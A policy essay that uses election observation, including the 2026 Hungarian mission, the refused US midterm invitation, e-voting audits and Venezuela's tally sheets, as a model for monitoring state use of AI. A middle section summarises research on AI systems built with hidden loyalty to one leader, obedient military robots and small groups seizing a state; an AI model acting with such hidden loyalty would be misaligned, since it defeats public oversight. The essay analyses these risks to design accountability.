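# Election observation as a model for monitoring state AI power, and where it fails

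## What election observers do and what a monitor of state AI would have to watch

In election observation, outsiders watch a country's election, assess it against published standards and report publicly on it. International bodies and private organisations send these observers in teams called observation missions. The government holding the election lets them in, and they have no power to correct what they see. The best-known sender of missions across North America, Europe and Central Asia is the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), part of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a body of 57 states. ODIHR has sent more than 470 missions in a little over 30 years.

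Governments now use artificial intelligence in surveillance, policing, intelligence and war, and outsiders see little of it. Election observation is one possible model for a body that would monitor this use, because it already gives foreigners access to sensitive state business and makes their findings public. Whether the model fits depends on how a mission gains access, what it examines, and the terms it works under.

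### One mission, from invitation to final report

Hungary elected a new parliament on 12 April 2026, after 16 years of government by Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz. The authorities invited ODIHR to observe, and from 15 to 19 December 2025 two of its election advisers and a colleague from the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly carried out a needs assessment. They met officials, political parties, journalists and civil society groups. ODIHR uses such visits to decide whether to observe and in what form. Under the OSCE's *Election Observation Handbook*, it can send a full mission, a limited one without polling-day teams, a small group of experts, or nobody. It may stay away because everybody already trusts the election, because there is no real political competition, or because the government has ignored past advice so thoroughly that new advice would only repeat it. Everyone the team met in Hungary,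 including the authorities, welcomed observers, and ODIHR (2026) recommended a full mission with 18 long-term and 200 short-term observers.

The OSCE states agreed in Copenhagen in 1990 to welcome election observers. The OSCE handbook treats that agreement as a standing invitation, so in principle no separate invitation is necessary, but governments send one each time. A government can also refuse, as the United States did for its 2026 midterm elections.

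According to ODIHR's opening announcement (2026), the mission began work on 26 February with 15 experts in Budapest. Eighteen long-term observers followed from 7 March, spread across eight locations. The experts divide the work by subject. A legal analyst follows complaints and court cases, a media analyst measures the amount and tone of each party's coverage, and an election analyst attends meetings of the election authorities.

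Through this slow work, observers can learn things the paperwork leaves out. Hungary's National Election Commission published its decisions and the overall vote on each, but not how individual members voted, and it did not stream its sessions. Observers who attended saw nine of the 15 voting members regularly vote as a bloc on election disputes. Parliament had elected seven of the nine, and the governing parties had delegated the other two. The mission published ODIHR's *Interim Report* (2026) on 27 March, about two weeks before the vote.

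On polling day, parliamentarians from the OSCE and the Council of Europe joined the team, bringing it to 389 observers from 47 countries. The observers watched voting in 1,431 polling stations, counting in 122, and the adding-up of results in 78 local offices. Hungary had 10,047 polling station commissions, so they saw voting at about one in seven. The complete list of stations is a sampling frame, meaning that one can draw a representative sample from it. Because the list exists, a finding such as "more than one person in a booth at 9 per cent of stations observed" is also evidence about stations that nobody visited, provided the choice of stations was reasonably balanced.

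The mission published its conclusions the next day in ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026). It found that voters had a genuine choice and that polling day went well nearly everywhere observers looked, but that there was "no level playing field" because the ruling party's use of public office and state resources had blurred the line between party and state. Orbán had conceded within hours of the polls closing, so the statement wasn't needed to calm a dispute over the result. ODIHR called its conclusions provisional because complaints and the final results were still to come.

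The mission left on 22 April. ODIHR (2026) released the final report on 30 November, more than seven months after the vote, although the handbook's norm is about two months after the electoral process ends. The recommendations include an explicit ban on misusing state resources in campaigns and a legal right for Hungarian citizens to observe their own elections. All OSCE states have promised to follow up promptly on such recommendations, but no one can force them to. In January, ODIHR had already noted that many of its earlier recommendations to Hungary, including some on these two subjects, remained unaddressed.

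### The Declaration of Principles

The *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* (2005) sets out the common rules for this work. The ACE Project, an online reference library on elections, reproduces it in full and reports that 22 organisations first endorsed it at a ceremony at the United Nations. The number has since passed 50. Because the endorsers are the organisations that observe elections, anyone borrowing the text would be borrowing a promise among observers about when they will go and how they will behave, not a treaty under which governments must admit them.

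Paragraph 4 defines observation as gathering information on the laws, institutions and processes of an election, analysing it impartially, and drawing conclusions about the character of the process. Observers may recommend improvements but must not interfere. Under ODIHR's code of conduct, an observer may ask an official questions and point out an irregularity, but may not tell the official what to do about it.

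To keep missions independent, paragraph 6 bars anyone with a political, economic or other conflict of interest from joining. Missions should not take money or infrastructural support from the government whose election they observe, and they should disclose their funders on reasonable request. For the Hungarian mission, the OSCE PA (2026), the parliamentary partner, had its members and staff sign a code of conduct confirming that they had no such conflicts. It is harder to tell how well such rules work in practice. Under paragraph 7, missions announce their presence, mandate and membership, then publish a preliminary statement and a final report. They may also brief officials privately, but they must still publish.

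Paragraphs 9 and 11 are in tension. Paragraph 9 says missions must respect the host country's sovereignty and obey its laws. They should also, under paragraph 11, stay away if people are likely to read their presence as approval of a clearly undemocratic process, and if they do go, they should say publicly that their presence is not approval. A monitor of government AI would face both problems. A government could limit by law what the monitor may see, then cite the monitor's presence as proof that it has nothing to hide.

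The conditions of access are in paragraph 12. A mission should not go ahead unless the host country provides:

- an invitation, or some other sign of willingness, early enough for observers to study the whole process;
- unimpeded access to every stage of the election and to all election technology, with no non-disclosure agreements;
- access to everyone concerned, including security officials whose work bears on the election;
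- freedom of movement throughout the country;
- freedom to publish findings without interference;
- no official say in who the observers are or how many come;
- accreditation for all of them on clear and reasonable terms;
- no official interference in the mission's activities;
- no threats or reprisals against anyone, citizen or foreigner, who works for the mission or gives it information.

Organisations may ask for these guarantees in writing. Their main leverage is the threat of staying away, which works only on a government that wants their approval. Most governments want their elections to look legitimate, but it is much less clear that an intelligence agency wants or needs anyone's approval of its software.

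Paragraphs 14 to 17 cover the domestic groups that monitor an election. Parties and candidates have a stake in the result and should be free to watch every part of the process, including the electronic parts. Citizens' groups have a right to do the same. Missions should talk to both, check what they hear independently, and report when a government shuts these groups out. Hungary partly shuts them out, since its law lets parties send representatives into polling stations but makes no provision for non-partisan citizen observers. A small foreign team depends heavily on these domestic groups. The losing side in an election always has a motive to look for fraud and usually has a right to be present, but nobody has comparable standing inside a secret surveillance programme.

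### State AI power and the checks it can remove

State AI power is what a government can use AI to do to people or rival institutions, especially in surveillance, policing, intelligence and the use of force. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI on society, singles out roughly these areas in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* because governments hold exclusive powers there and existing oversight is already weak. A monitor here is a body that finds out and reports how officials use that power, and that sits outside the chain of command it watches.

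A monitor of state AI would first need to know which systems exist, which is harder than listing polling stations. The same general-purpose model might draft letters for one office and help another choose targets, so the monitor would need a list of uses rather than product names.

The monitor would also need to know who commands each system, who can change its instructions, and how it behaves when an order conflicts with the law. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a scenario in which an army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule on which comes first. An inspector would have to look for evidence of this in training documents and test results, because watching the robots on parade would not reveal it.

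A monitor would also have to watch whom officials use the systems against. A tool for sifting phone records is lawful or abusive depending on whose records go into it and on what authority, so the monitor would need logs of actual use. Forethought worries that cheap data processing could let a government prosecute its political enemies on an unprecedented scale, which the monitor could not detect from any single search.

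Finally, a monitor would have to ask which human checks a system removes, because most worries about state AI power concern the loss of those checks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have stayed at least loosely tied to their citizens' interests because they need people to run them. Soldiers and police who come from the population can refuse particular orders, which limits how badly a government can harm that population. Forethought gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. If AI systems take over such jobs, a leader needs fewer people to agree. Forethought also warns that developers could build systems with a hidden loyalty to one person, and that a few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems for themselves. In the extreme, it argues, a very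 small group could seize a state, even an established democracy.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) is about the balance of power between the US president and the other branches of government. Civil servants who refuse to break the law have some legal protection, and those who break it may face prosecution under a later president, but neither fact gives software a reason to refuse. People also leak, and the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because insiders spoke up. AI agents may act too quickly for a court to stop them, and their actions online may be impossible to trace to a government. The paper also describes a "double black box", in which national security secrecy surrounds systems that are already hard to understand.

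Insiders who can leak information are a check on government, and they are also the people a monitor would interview. The last guarantee in paragraph 12 is meant to protect informants, so it is less useful in an office that has no staff left to act as informants.

There are reasons for some caution about the argument. *AI-Enabled Coups* concerns systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons design and strategic planning, and that governments have deployed in the army and the civil service. O'Keefe and colleagues think existing systems are enough to create many of the risks they describe, but they do not oppose AI in government. They accept that people can reasonably differ over how much bureaucratic friction to keep, since some of it protects citizens and some only delays lawful policy. They expect developers to optimise government AI for obedience unless the law requires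 otherwise. Forethought expects real pressure to make such systems follow the law even if nobody intervenes, but fears that leaders will overcome it. A monitor with access to a given system could find out which expectation is right in that case.

However, Forethought also argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they reason in text and leave records automatically, and other AI systems can search those records for suspicious behaviour. This seems right, and it could make a monitor of state AI better informed than any election observer, but only if someone outside the chain of command gets the records.

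### Consent, visibility, timing and audience

Outsiders often won't get these records because they are secret by law. A government restricts classified information to vetted people who need it for their work. A security clearance is the government's formal decision, after a background check, that a person may see such information up to a certain level, and the government can usually withdraw it. An AI use-case inventory, by contrast, is a government agency's own published list of how it uses or plans to use AI.

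Election observation and the monitoring of state AI can be compared on consent, visibility, timing and audience. The same comparisons apply equally to other ways of inspecting what governments do. On several of these points the two differ partly in degree, since good observation missions already do much more than watch people vote.

Election observers need the state's consent, which generally means a new invitation for each election, even where the state has made a general promise to invite them. A monitor of state AI that needed permission for each system would probably get it only for the harmless ones. The alternative is standing access, a right of entry granted once, in law or treaty.

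Visibility is what the monitor can see once it is inside. Voting and counting happen at listed locations, and the procedure is open even though each ballot is secret. A monitor of secret AI systems has no such list unless the government draws one up. Still, election missions already examine some things that are hard to see. In Hungary, observers examined campaign finance and tracked AI-generated videos on social media. Paragraph 5 of the Declaration also provides for specialised missions that cover only electronic technology, as long as they state publicly how limited their conclusions are. Some state AI can also be found through contracts, court cases and inventories.

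Election observers schedule their reporting around a known date, whereas an AI system may run every day and change with any software update. The Declaration narrows this difference by requiring missions to watch the periods before and after the vote and to avoid overrating polling day. ODIHR's team spent eight weeks in Hungary, where ODIHR had observed six earlier parliamentary elections. But it left each time, and a final report that takes seven months is of limited use against a system that can act before a judge has read the complaint.

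The two tasks differ most in who gets to read the findings. An election mission reports to the public. Its individual observers avoid commenting to journalists, but only so that the head of mission can speak for all of them. A monitor with access to classified systems would have to restrict some of its findings to cleared readers, such as a parliamentary committee or a court, and the public would have to take those findings on trust. The monitor also could not adopt the Declaration's rules unchanged, because paragraph 12 rules out non-disclosure agreements about the technology under observation, and people who receive a clearance normally have to promise secrecy.

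## The 2026 US midterms: what a refused invitation reveals

An election observation mission starts with an invitation, and the United States did not send one for the congressional midterms of 3 November 2026. ODIHR (2026) and the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly announced on 23 September, six weeks before the vote, that they had received none. They had observed all 12 federal elections since 2002, six of them midterms, at the US government's invitation each time.

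In 2018, during Donald Trump's first term, ODIHR carried out its needs assessment in May and opened its mission on 3 October. In 2026 there was no assessment, which was an early sign of the refusal. ODIHR sends its assessment team only after it receives an invitation, a spokesperson told Cohen (2026) in *These international observers have monitored US elections for decades*, and in mid-September it was still waiting for one. The standing invitation of 1990 was not enough to get even a small assessment team into the country.

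### The government's defence and the OSCE's position

The administration gave two justifications. A State Department official said the OSCE should spend its limited resources on elections where observers could make more difference, according to Hindustan Times' *US joins Russia, Belarus; Trump administration refuses international election observers for midterms* (2026). The White House appealed to sovereignty. Its spokesperson Lauren Bis said American citizens would administer and observe American elections, according to Heilprin's *White House defends excluding OSCE observers at U.S. midterms* (2026).

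The first argument has some merit, since ODIHR does skip elections that everybody already trusts. But ODIHR makes that judgement itself, after an assessment that the government never let it carry out. Washington had also been trying to reduce the OSCE's resources. In December 2025 it told the organisation to cut its annual budget by at least 15 million euros by the end of 2026, according to ZDFheute's *US-Zwischenwahlen in den USA* (2026), and a senior official threatened that the United States would otherwise leave.

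The second argument conflicts with the Copenhagen commitment to invite observers, and ODIHR had already called the decision "not in line" with it. ODIHR's director, Maria Telalian, added that observation is an independent assessment for voters, officials and candidates, not a judgement on a country.

ODIHR was harsher about Russia, which refused observers for its parliamentary elections in the same year. In ODIHR's *Russian Federation continues to violate international commitments in a worrying pattern* (2026), the president of the Parliamentary Assembly called that refusal a "serious breach". Russia's record explains much of the difference. OSCE observers had already been absent from its two previous nationwide votes, and official pressure had led to the break-up of Golos, an independent Russian election-monitoring group. The OSCE announced no penalty against either Russia or the United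 States. The Copenhagen commitment is a political promise that no court enforces.

### What observers could still do

Even an invited mission saw only a little of the 2024 US election. ODIHR had 15 experts in Washington and 64 long-term observers, and the joint mission fielded 250 people on election day (ODIHR, 2025), in a country where more than 8,000 local jurisdictions run elections. Seventeen states barred international observers by law. Several state election officials refused or ignored requests to meet, often because they worried about foreign interference. The federal government can invite a mission, but the states decide whether it may enter a polling station. A monitor of state AI could face the same problem if a president or prime minister welcomed it but each agency set its own rules for access.

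The refusal therefore deprived the public of an outside assessment of the whole process more than of a view of most polling stations. ODIHR had wanted to analyse changes in election law since 2024. A lawyer abroad can still read new statutes and court rulings, but cannot easily find out how local officials apply them. A monitor shut out of a secret government AI programme would have far less public material to read.

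Americans had to do the observing inside the country themselves. CIVICUS's *USA* (2026), an article by an international alliance of civil society groups, describes a network that trained volunteers to watch polling stations and counting centres across Michigan. The Carter Center, which has observed more than 100 elections around the world, is one of the network's two founders. The Justice Department was also sending about 1,000 monitors, its largest such operation ever. CIVICUS expected them to go mostly to Democratic strongholds, and some states planned to keep them away from polling stations. The White House spoke of observation by American citizens, which describes both groups, but the Justice Department's monitors answer to an administration with a stake in the result.

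### Why cheating governments began to invite observers

In *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011), the political scientist Susan Hyde offers an explanation of why a missing invitation attracts so much attention. Before the 1960s, sovereign states hardly ever hosted election observers. Then a few governments that meant to hold honest elections, but whose reputations were uncertain, began inviting foreign observers to show that they were honest. Western governments and international organisations increasingly rewarded democracy with aid, trade and membership, above all after the Cold War, which gave governments more reason to invite observers. As more honest governments did so, governments that did not began to look as if they intended to cheat.

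This left cheating leaders with the dilemma in Hyde's title. They could refuse observers, look like cheats and perhaps lose the rewards, or invite observers and risk exposure. Many invited them and hoped to cheat in ways the observers would miss. In Hyde's account, governments took up the practice to win support for themselves, so no great power had to impose it.

As evidence, she collected data on national elections from 1960 to 2006, when observers went from being rare to attending about four in five elections. She used cases such as Haiti, Peru, Togo and Zimbabwe to show that foreign benefits could depend on how a government ran its elections. She also needed to show that inviting observers harms a government that cheats, since a signal that anyone can send without consequence carries no information. For this she studied Armenia's 2003 presidential election, where observers visited polling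 stations chosen almost at random. In the first round, the incumbent's vote share was about six percentage points lower at the stations they visited, which suggests that their presence deterred fraud.

Some scholars put less weight on signalling. Judith Kelley, a political scientist at Duke University, argued in 2008 that changing beliefs about democracy and human rights, and the people who campaigned for them, also spread election observation. If those beliefs were a major cause, campaigners could start a similar norm for AI monitors, but if rewards were the main cause, somebody has to supply the rewards first. Hyde's worldwide data cannot fully settle this, because the rewards, the beliefs and the number of organisations offering observers all grew at about the same time.

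Observers may also shift abuse elsewhere instead of reducing it. Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno found in 2012 that monitoring by respected organisations was associated with later declines in the rule of law, administrative performance and media freedom. They suggest that leaders who expect scrutiny on polling day manipulate the courts and the press instead. Leaders can also invite sympathetic observers in place of critical ones. Both tactics make an invitation weaker evidence of honesty, but a flat refusal remains as suspicious as before.

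The theory fits the United States less well than it fits Armenia. Long-established democracies had little to prove. For decades they held elections without foreign observers, and nobody took this as a sign of fraud. The US refusal attracted notice because the country had hosted foreign observers for more than 20 years.

### The signal in numbers

A worked example with invented numbers shows how much an outsider should learn from a refusal. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 governments abuse their power. Someone who knows nothing else about a government would then put the chance of abuse at 20%.

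If 200 of 1,000 governments are abusers, and abusers refuse election observers 50% of the time while honest governments refuse them 5% of the time, then 100 abusers and 40 honest governments will refuse. A refusal therefore raises the chance that a government is an abuser from 20% to about 71% (100 of 140).

Now suppose that a monitor asks to see the same governments' secret AI systems. Honest governments refuse 95% of the time, because they have real secrets to protect, and abusers refuse 99% of the time. Of the 958 refusals, 760 come from honest governments and 198 from abusers. The chance that a government that refuses is an abuser is therefore about 21%, compared with 20% before the refusal.

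Abusers refuse AI monitors far more often than they refuse election observers, but refusing AI monitors is much weaker evidence of abuse. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely an abuser is to refuse than an honest government is. An abuser is ten times as likely to refuse election observers, but only about 1.04 times as likely to refuse AI monitors. Most honest governments would have to admit AI monitors before the public could infer much from a refusal. If abusers still refused 99% of the time, the honest refusal rate would have to fall from 95% to about 25% for a refusal to raise the chance of abuse to 50%.

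An invitation norm therefore works only if many states are willing to invite observers. Refusing must also have consequences, or honest governments will not bother to invite anyone, and there must be no respectable reason to refuse. Elections come close to meeting that last condition, since the procedure is public anyway and a government has little to lose by letting foreigners watch it. With AI, a government can argue, often correctly, that without secrecy an adversary would learn what its systems can do and how to evade them.

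With the same invented numbers, forty honest governments and two abusers would admit AI monitors, so an invitation would lower the estimated chance that a government is an abuser from 20% to about 5%. When most governments refuse, one that volunteers can stand out, much as Hyde thinks the first hosts of election observers did. But this depends on abusers finding it hard to do the same. If they could show the monitor some harmless systems and hide the rest, more of them would volunteer. Once they volunteered as often as honest governments, an invitation would no longer help the public tell the two apart. An invitation is therefore useful evidence only if the monitor can see enough to expose abuse.

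Kelley applied similar reasoning to the midterms. She told Cohen that an invitation would have been more surprising than a refusal, given the administration's view of international organisations, and that the refusal "doesn't send any new signals". This seems right, because an administration that dislikes such bodies would probably refuse whether or not it planned to interfere with the vote. The refusal is therefore better evidence of the dislike than of any plan, though someone with no firm opinion of the administration could still reasonably have become more worried. The president's party lost both chambers of Congress, according to a photo caption beside The Fulcrum's *The New Fight Over Election Observation*. That loss does not show that the election was fair, since Hungary's ruling party also lost after skewing the contest in its own favour.

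### What could make a refusal costly

Any penalty for refusing observers would also have to cover governments that obstruct them without refusing. Tajikistan delayed observers' accreditation in 2025 until ODIHR cancelled its mission, according to The Fulcrum. Georgia invited ODIHR less than a month before its local elections that year, too late for credible observation. An agency that did not want an AI monitor could similarly delay the monitor's security clearances.

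Criticism at home is the mildest consequence of refusing observers. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Ranking Member Shaheen Condemns Unprecedented Move to Block International Observers* (2026), Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the decision risked undermining public trust in elections. But the voters the administration had to fear were thinking about fuel prices, the war with Iran and immigration raids. Access for AI monitors is an even more obscure subject and is likely to decide few elections.

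In Hyde's account, governments invited election observers largely because of foreign aid. Aid gives donors strong influence over poor governments that depend on it, but no influence over the United States or China, which lead in AI and do not depend on it. That influence may also be weakening where it used to work. The Trump administration has cut funding for groups that assess elections abroad to recognised standards, and a leader has less reason to fear a bad report if the largest donor has stopped paying for such reports.

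Allies have more to bargain with, because governments that share intelligence and fight together need each other's cooperation. An ally could ask for independent checks on an AI system before feeding its own citizens' data into it. But the strongest partner in an alliance usually needs the others least. Washington's threat to leave the OSCE put pressure on the observers, who had nothing comparable to threaten in return.

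Trade pressure can influence even a powerful state. In 2020 the European Union's Court of Justice struck down an arrangement that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, partly because US surveillance law protected Europeans too little. American companies wanted the data to keep flowing, and in 2022 President Joe Biden ordered new limits on surveillance and set up a review court for complaints from abroad. This is probably the most encouraging precedent, since it changed the rules for US intelligence agencies. It gave Europeans a way to complain, but it gave no outside monitor a right to inspect anything.

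When a government has to buy its AI from someone else, the company selling it or the exporting country could make independent monitoring a condition of sale. This could work if the buyer has no other source of comparable systems. It would do little if the government has several competing suppliers at home, because a company that insisted on monitors could lose the contract to one that did not.

Reciprocity was once part of the appeal of election observation. Tsereteli and Santos (2018), in *For 25 years Russians and Americans have observed each other's elections*, presented the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's mission to that year's US midterms as part of a long exchange. In 2026, neither Russia nor the United States admitted OSCE observers. Other countries could respond by turning away American observers, who had watched votes in Honduras and Colombia in the year before the refusal. But a small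 state that needs American goodwill would hesitate.

Reciprocity could be a stronger motive between AI rivals, because each would badly want to see the other's military systems. But each would also want to hide its own, and neither would consider the other's officials impartial. They would need to agree on limits to what inspectors may see and guarantee that neither side can simply stop inviting them. To avoid depending on such invitations, nuclear inspectors rely on access that states grant in advance by treaty.

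## Electronic voting: observers facing software

Observers invited into a polling station cannot see what a voting machine does with a vote. Almost every OSCE state now uses some digital technology in its elections, according to OSCE/ODIHR's *Handbook for the Observation of Information and Communication Technologies (ICT) in Elections* (2024). Some use it only to register voters or add up results, while others let machines record the votes. The important steps therefore happen inside software, where nobody can watch them. Election observers have already met this problem, and a monitor of state AI would face it constantly.

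### What a paper count lets people check

When officials count paper ballots by hand, anyone in the room can check their work. Onlookers can see that the box is empty before voting starts and that each voter puts in one ballot. After the polls close, they can watch officials empty the box and read the ballots, and keep their own tally. Someone who wants to cheat has to do it in front of opponents, at one polling station after another. If a candidate disputes the result, officials can recount the same ballots.

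The Declaration of Principles community's *General principles and guidelines related to ICT and elections* (2022) sets the same requirements for paper and software. Voters must be able to cast the votes they intend, officials must count those votes as cast, and nobody may add or remove any. Observers can follow nearly all of this by eye when the votes are on paper.

A machine that keeps votes only in its memory removes these checks. Voters see their choice on the screen but cannot see what the machine stores. Officials press a button and read out a total. A recount adds up the same stored figures, so it repeats any error made in recording the votes. Fraud also spreads more easily, because one dishonest programmer could alter the software for thousands of machines. *Observing Electronic Voting* (Stonestreet and Davis-Roberts, 2010), a paper for the Carter Center, called parts of such systems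 "inherently unobservable".

### How observers responded

Under paragraph 12(b) of the Declaration of Principles, in the ACE Project's reproduction, a host country must give observation missions access to election technology and to the process of certifying it. Certification is a formal finding that a system meets a set of requirements. The same paragraph bars missions from certifying anything themselves.

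Missions may not certify voting machines, even though their experts could be the most trusted people available to do it. Stonestreet and Davis-Roberts explain that a mission's job is to assess the election as a whole, and OSCE/ODIHR adds that the state is responsible for making sure its systems work. A mission that had approved the machines would also find it awkward to criticise them later. A monitor of state AI would do well to adopt the same rule, because a government could otherwise present the monitor's approval as a licence, and the next software update could make that approval worthless.

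The Declaration also rules out non-disclosure agreements, which protects a mission's freedom to report. Observers often get less than the Declaration says they should demand. Stonestreet and Davis-Roberts accept that observers may not get full access because of suppliers' intellectual property and system security.

Observer organisations also differ over whether observers may test voting devices themselves. Stonestreet and Davis-Roberts would let a mission test devices outside the voting period, as long as it does not try to hack them. OSCE/ODIHR allows its observers only to watch other people's tests. Its missions can include a technology analyst, who mostly examines how well others have checked the system.

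The analyst starts with certification. The certifying body should be independent of both the supplier and the election authorities, and have enough time, money and information to do the job. The analyst also asks whether officials wrote the requirements before they chose a system or tailored them to one they already had, and whether the machines in use run the certified version. Specialists can check the version with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes completely if anyone alters the file even slightly.

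Source code is the program as its programmers wrote it. Stonestreet and Davis-Roberts doubt that a mission will have the time or access to review it thoroughly. They advise observers to find out whether local experts have reviewed it, and whether anyone can confirm that the reviewed code is the code on the machines.

OSCE/ODIHR wants election officials to keep detailed minutes of who worked on the system, when and how. It also recommends separation of duty, which requires two people to operate the system so that each can check the other.

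A paper trail partly restores the old kind of count. The machine prints each vote on a slip, which the voter checks before it goes into a box. If the printer uses one continuous roll, the slips stay in the order in which people voted, and someone who noted the order of voters could work out who voted for whom. The slips are useful only if somebody counts them. Stonestreet and Davis-Roberts call for a full count or a proper random sample before officials announce the result. OSCE/ODIHR adds that the law should specify what happens when the paper and machine counts differ, because an audit achieves little if nobody has to act on it.

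ODIHR also asks its missions to find out whether anyone uses the access the law provides. Parties and citizens' groups sometimes stay away because they lack the expertise or can learn nothing useful from what they are able to see. This would probably be a bigger problem with AI, because few parliamentary staff or campaigners could understand a model's test results.

All this guidance has observers review other people's checks instead of watching the count themselves. That is sensible for a small team that arrives late, but it works only if the certifiers and reviewers were honest and competent. ODIHR recognises this danger and holds that a count that relies solely on trust in officials and suppliers falls short of OSCE commitments.

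### The German ruling

Germany's highest court went further. In the 2005 parliamentary election, some constituencies used voting computers from the Dutch company Nedap that stored votes only electronically. A federal technical institute had tested sample machines and the interior ministry had approved them, but the test reports and the source code stayed secret. Two people challenged the election, and the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment (2009) sets out both sides' arguments.

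The interior ministry argued that an election could be public without anyone being able to check every technical detail. It also pointed out that local authorities stored their own machines, so a fraudster would have to get past each authority's precautions. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, replied with tests of a very similar Dutch model. After brief training, a person with modest technical knowledge could replace a machine's storage medium in under five minutes. A manipulated machine could also give one party a preset share of the vote and still pass a test election.

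Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the machines because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of the voting and the count "reliably and without any specialist knowledge of the subject", according to its press release, *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009). Neither official testing nor a printout of the machine's total could make up for the loss of that ability. The court would still allow machines that also record each vote in some other way, such as on a paper slip. *Voting machines*, a page by the federal returning officer (Bundeswahlleiterin), says the 2005 vote was the last federal election in which Germans could use voting machines.

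The court wanted citizens to be able to check the result without having to understand or trust the program, and it left open whether the authorities should have published the source code. Its standard could therefore apply to AI, even though experts cannot read a large model the way they read ordinary code. Monitors who followed it would put less effort into explaining a model's inner workings and more into keeping an independent record of what officials did with it.

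The court nevertheless let the 2005 election stand. It saw no sign that any machine had malfunctioned or that anyone could have manipulated one, and it thought any effect on the seats in parliament would be marginal at most. One complainant had argued that such evidence was impossible to find because the machines kept nothing that could reveal manipulation. It would be drastic to dissolve a parliament over a mere possibility, but a lack of evidence means little when the system could not have produced any. A government agency whose AI kept no records would benefit from the same lack of evidence.

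### Venezuela's tally sheets

Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024 shows what an independent record can do. President Nicolás Maduro's main opponent was Edmundo González. The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) describes a voting system that could be checked almost until the end.

Voters chose a candidate on a touchscreen. The machine stored the vote and printed a slip, which the voter checked and put in a box. When the polls closed, the machine printed a tally sheet showing each candidate's votes at that station, with the signatures of poll workers and party agents. The sheet also carried a hash of the machine's stored votes, a digital signature and a code that a phone could read. The machine then sent its results to the capital, and party agents were entitled to printed copies of the sheet. After voting ended, officials also chose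 just over half of the machines by lot, opened their boxes and counted the slips in public.

Counting the slips shows whether a machine recorded its votes correctly, while adding up the sheets shows whether the authorities reported the national total correctly. The public count of slips mattered too, because a sheet alone is the sort of summary printout that the German court found insufficient.

Before the vote, experts had unusually good access to the software. Ten academics, some representing the government and some the opposition, reviewed the code line by line in 2021, in 24 six-hour sessions. In 2024 they reviewed only the changes, which took about a day and a half. The opposition objected to much else in the campaign, but it told its supporters to trust the machines.

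That openness ended on election night. Only three officials could see the results as they came in. Shortly after midnight, with 80% of results received, the National Electoral Council announced that Maduro had won by 51.2% to 44.2%. It gave no breakdown by polling station, blaming a cyberattack that it later said had hit its website. As the Carter Center points out, the council could still have given the parties the figures on a flash drive. The council also cancelled three audits, including one that would have compared the machines' memories with the paper slips. It had signed an agreement promising the Carter Center full access, but never gave the Center the detailed results.

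By then, party agents all over the country had their own copies of the tally sheets. The opposition put the sheets online. *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents Venezuela 2024* (2024), by the Colombian observer group MOE, says anyone could download the images, which included signatures and security codes. The collection covered 24,532 of 30,026 polling stations, or 81.7%. On these sheets, González had 67.1% of the vote and Maduro 30.4%.

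The sheets were not a random sample, so voters at the missing stations could have voted very differently. The Carter Center therefore tested the case most favorable to Maduro. González led by 3,915,001 votes on the available sheets, and the missing stations had 3,576,544 registered voters. Even if all of them had voted for Maduro, González would still have won by 338,457 votes, or roughly 50% to 48%. The official result was impossible if the sheets were genuine.

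The government said the opposition's tally sheets were forgeries but offered no evidence. The Carter Center examined several originals and found that they had the right security paper, signatures and codes. It also compared the opposition's typed-up figures with the photographed sheets for 100 randomly chosen stations and found no discrepancies. Perhaps the best evidence that the sheets were genuine is that the ruling party, which also had agents at polling stations, could have published its own copies to prove a forgery but never did.

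The Carter Center concluded that the election did not meet international standards and was not democratic. One of its experts told the Organization of American States that the electronic voting system had worked, CBS News reported. On this evidence, the false result came from the people who announced it, and the voting machines helped to expose them.

The evidence did not change who governed. Venezuela's supreme court upheld the official result after a review that no opposition or independent observer attended, and González fled to Spain in September. The rights group Foro Penal counted more than 1,500 illegal arrests by 20 August. The sheets listed the names and identity numbers of the people who staffed the polling stations, so publishing them may also have put those people at risk.

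Officials had also obstructed the collection of the sheets. Some refused to give opposition agents their copies, and a new rule let agents work only at the station where they were registered to vote, which made it harder to cover the ruling party's strongholds. The opposition still obtained four sheets in five. A single office could break its promise to the Carter Center, but the government would have had to stop thousands of people on the same night to suppress the sheets. Outsiders could check the software's results because the voting process had given records to rivals before the authorities announced a winner.

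### A tally sheet for government AI

For state AI, the nearest equivalent would be a record that an agency cannot quietly change or withhold later. One candidate is a tamper-evident log. Suppose a police force uses AI to search for faces in camera footage. For each search, the software writes an entry with the time, the officer and the legal authority. It then calculates a hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash, so altering an old entry changes every later hash. Each night, the force sends the latest hash to an outside body. An inspector can later recalculate the chain, and if the result does not match the hash the outside body holds, somebody has tampered with the log.

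The hash reveals practically nothing about the searches, so even a secret agency could file one with a court or print it in a newspaper. But a hash is useless if the agency destroys or withholds the log, much as Venezuela's council withheld its results. The outside body would need a full copy of the log, which the agency could encrypt if the material was sensitive.

A log of this kind can show that nobody has changed its entries, but not that they were true or complete when written. In Venezuela, each voter could check their own slip, but people whom the police secretly search for cannot check anything, so someone else would have to keep a second record. If a judge must approve every search, and the court's register shows 400 approvals in a month when the log shows 430 searches, the force has 30 searches to explain. Phone companies that hand over data, and suppliers that charge for each use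 of a model, could provide records for similar comparisons. This works only where an outsider has to take part, because an agency that owns the data, the model and the computers could run searches that appear in nobody's records.

It also matters who holds the copies. A court is used to keeping secrets and can order an agency to explain itself, but judges usually wait for someone to bring a case. Venezuela's supreme court shows the danger of relying on a single body that may side with the government. A legislature includes the opposition, which has more reason to look for abuse, but the governing party often controls the committees. Opposition members would therefore need a right to open the records without the majority's consent.

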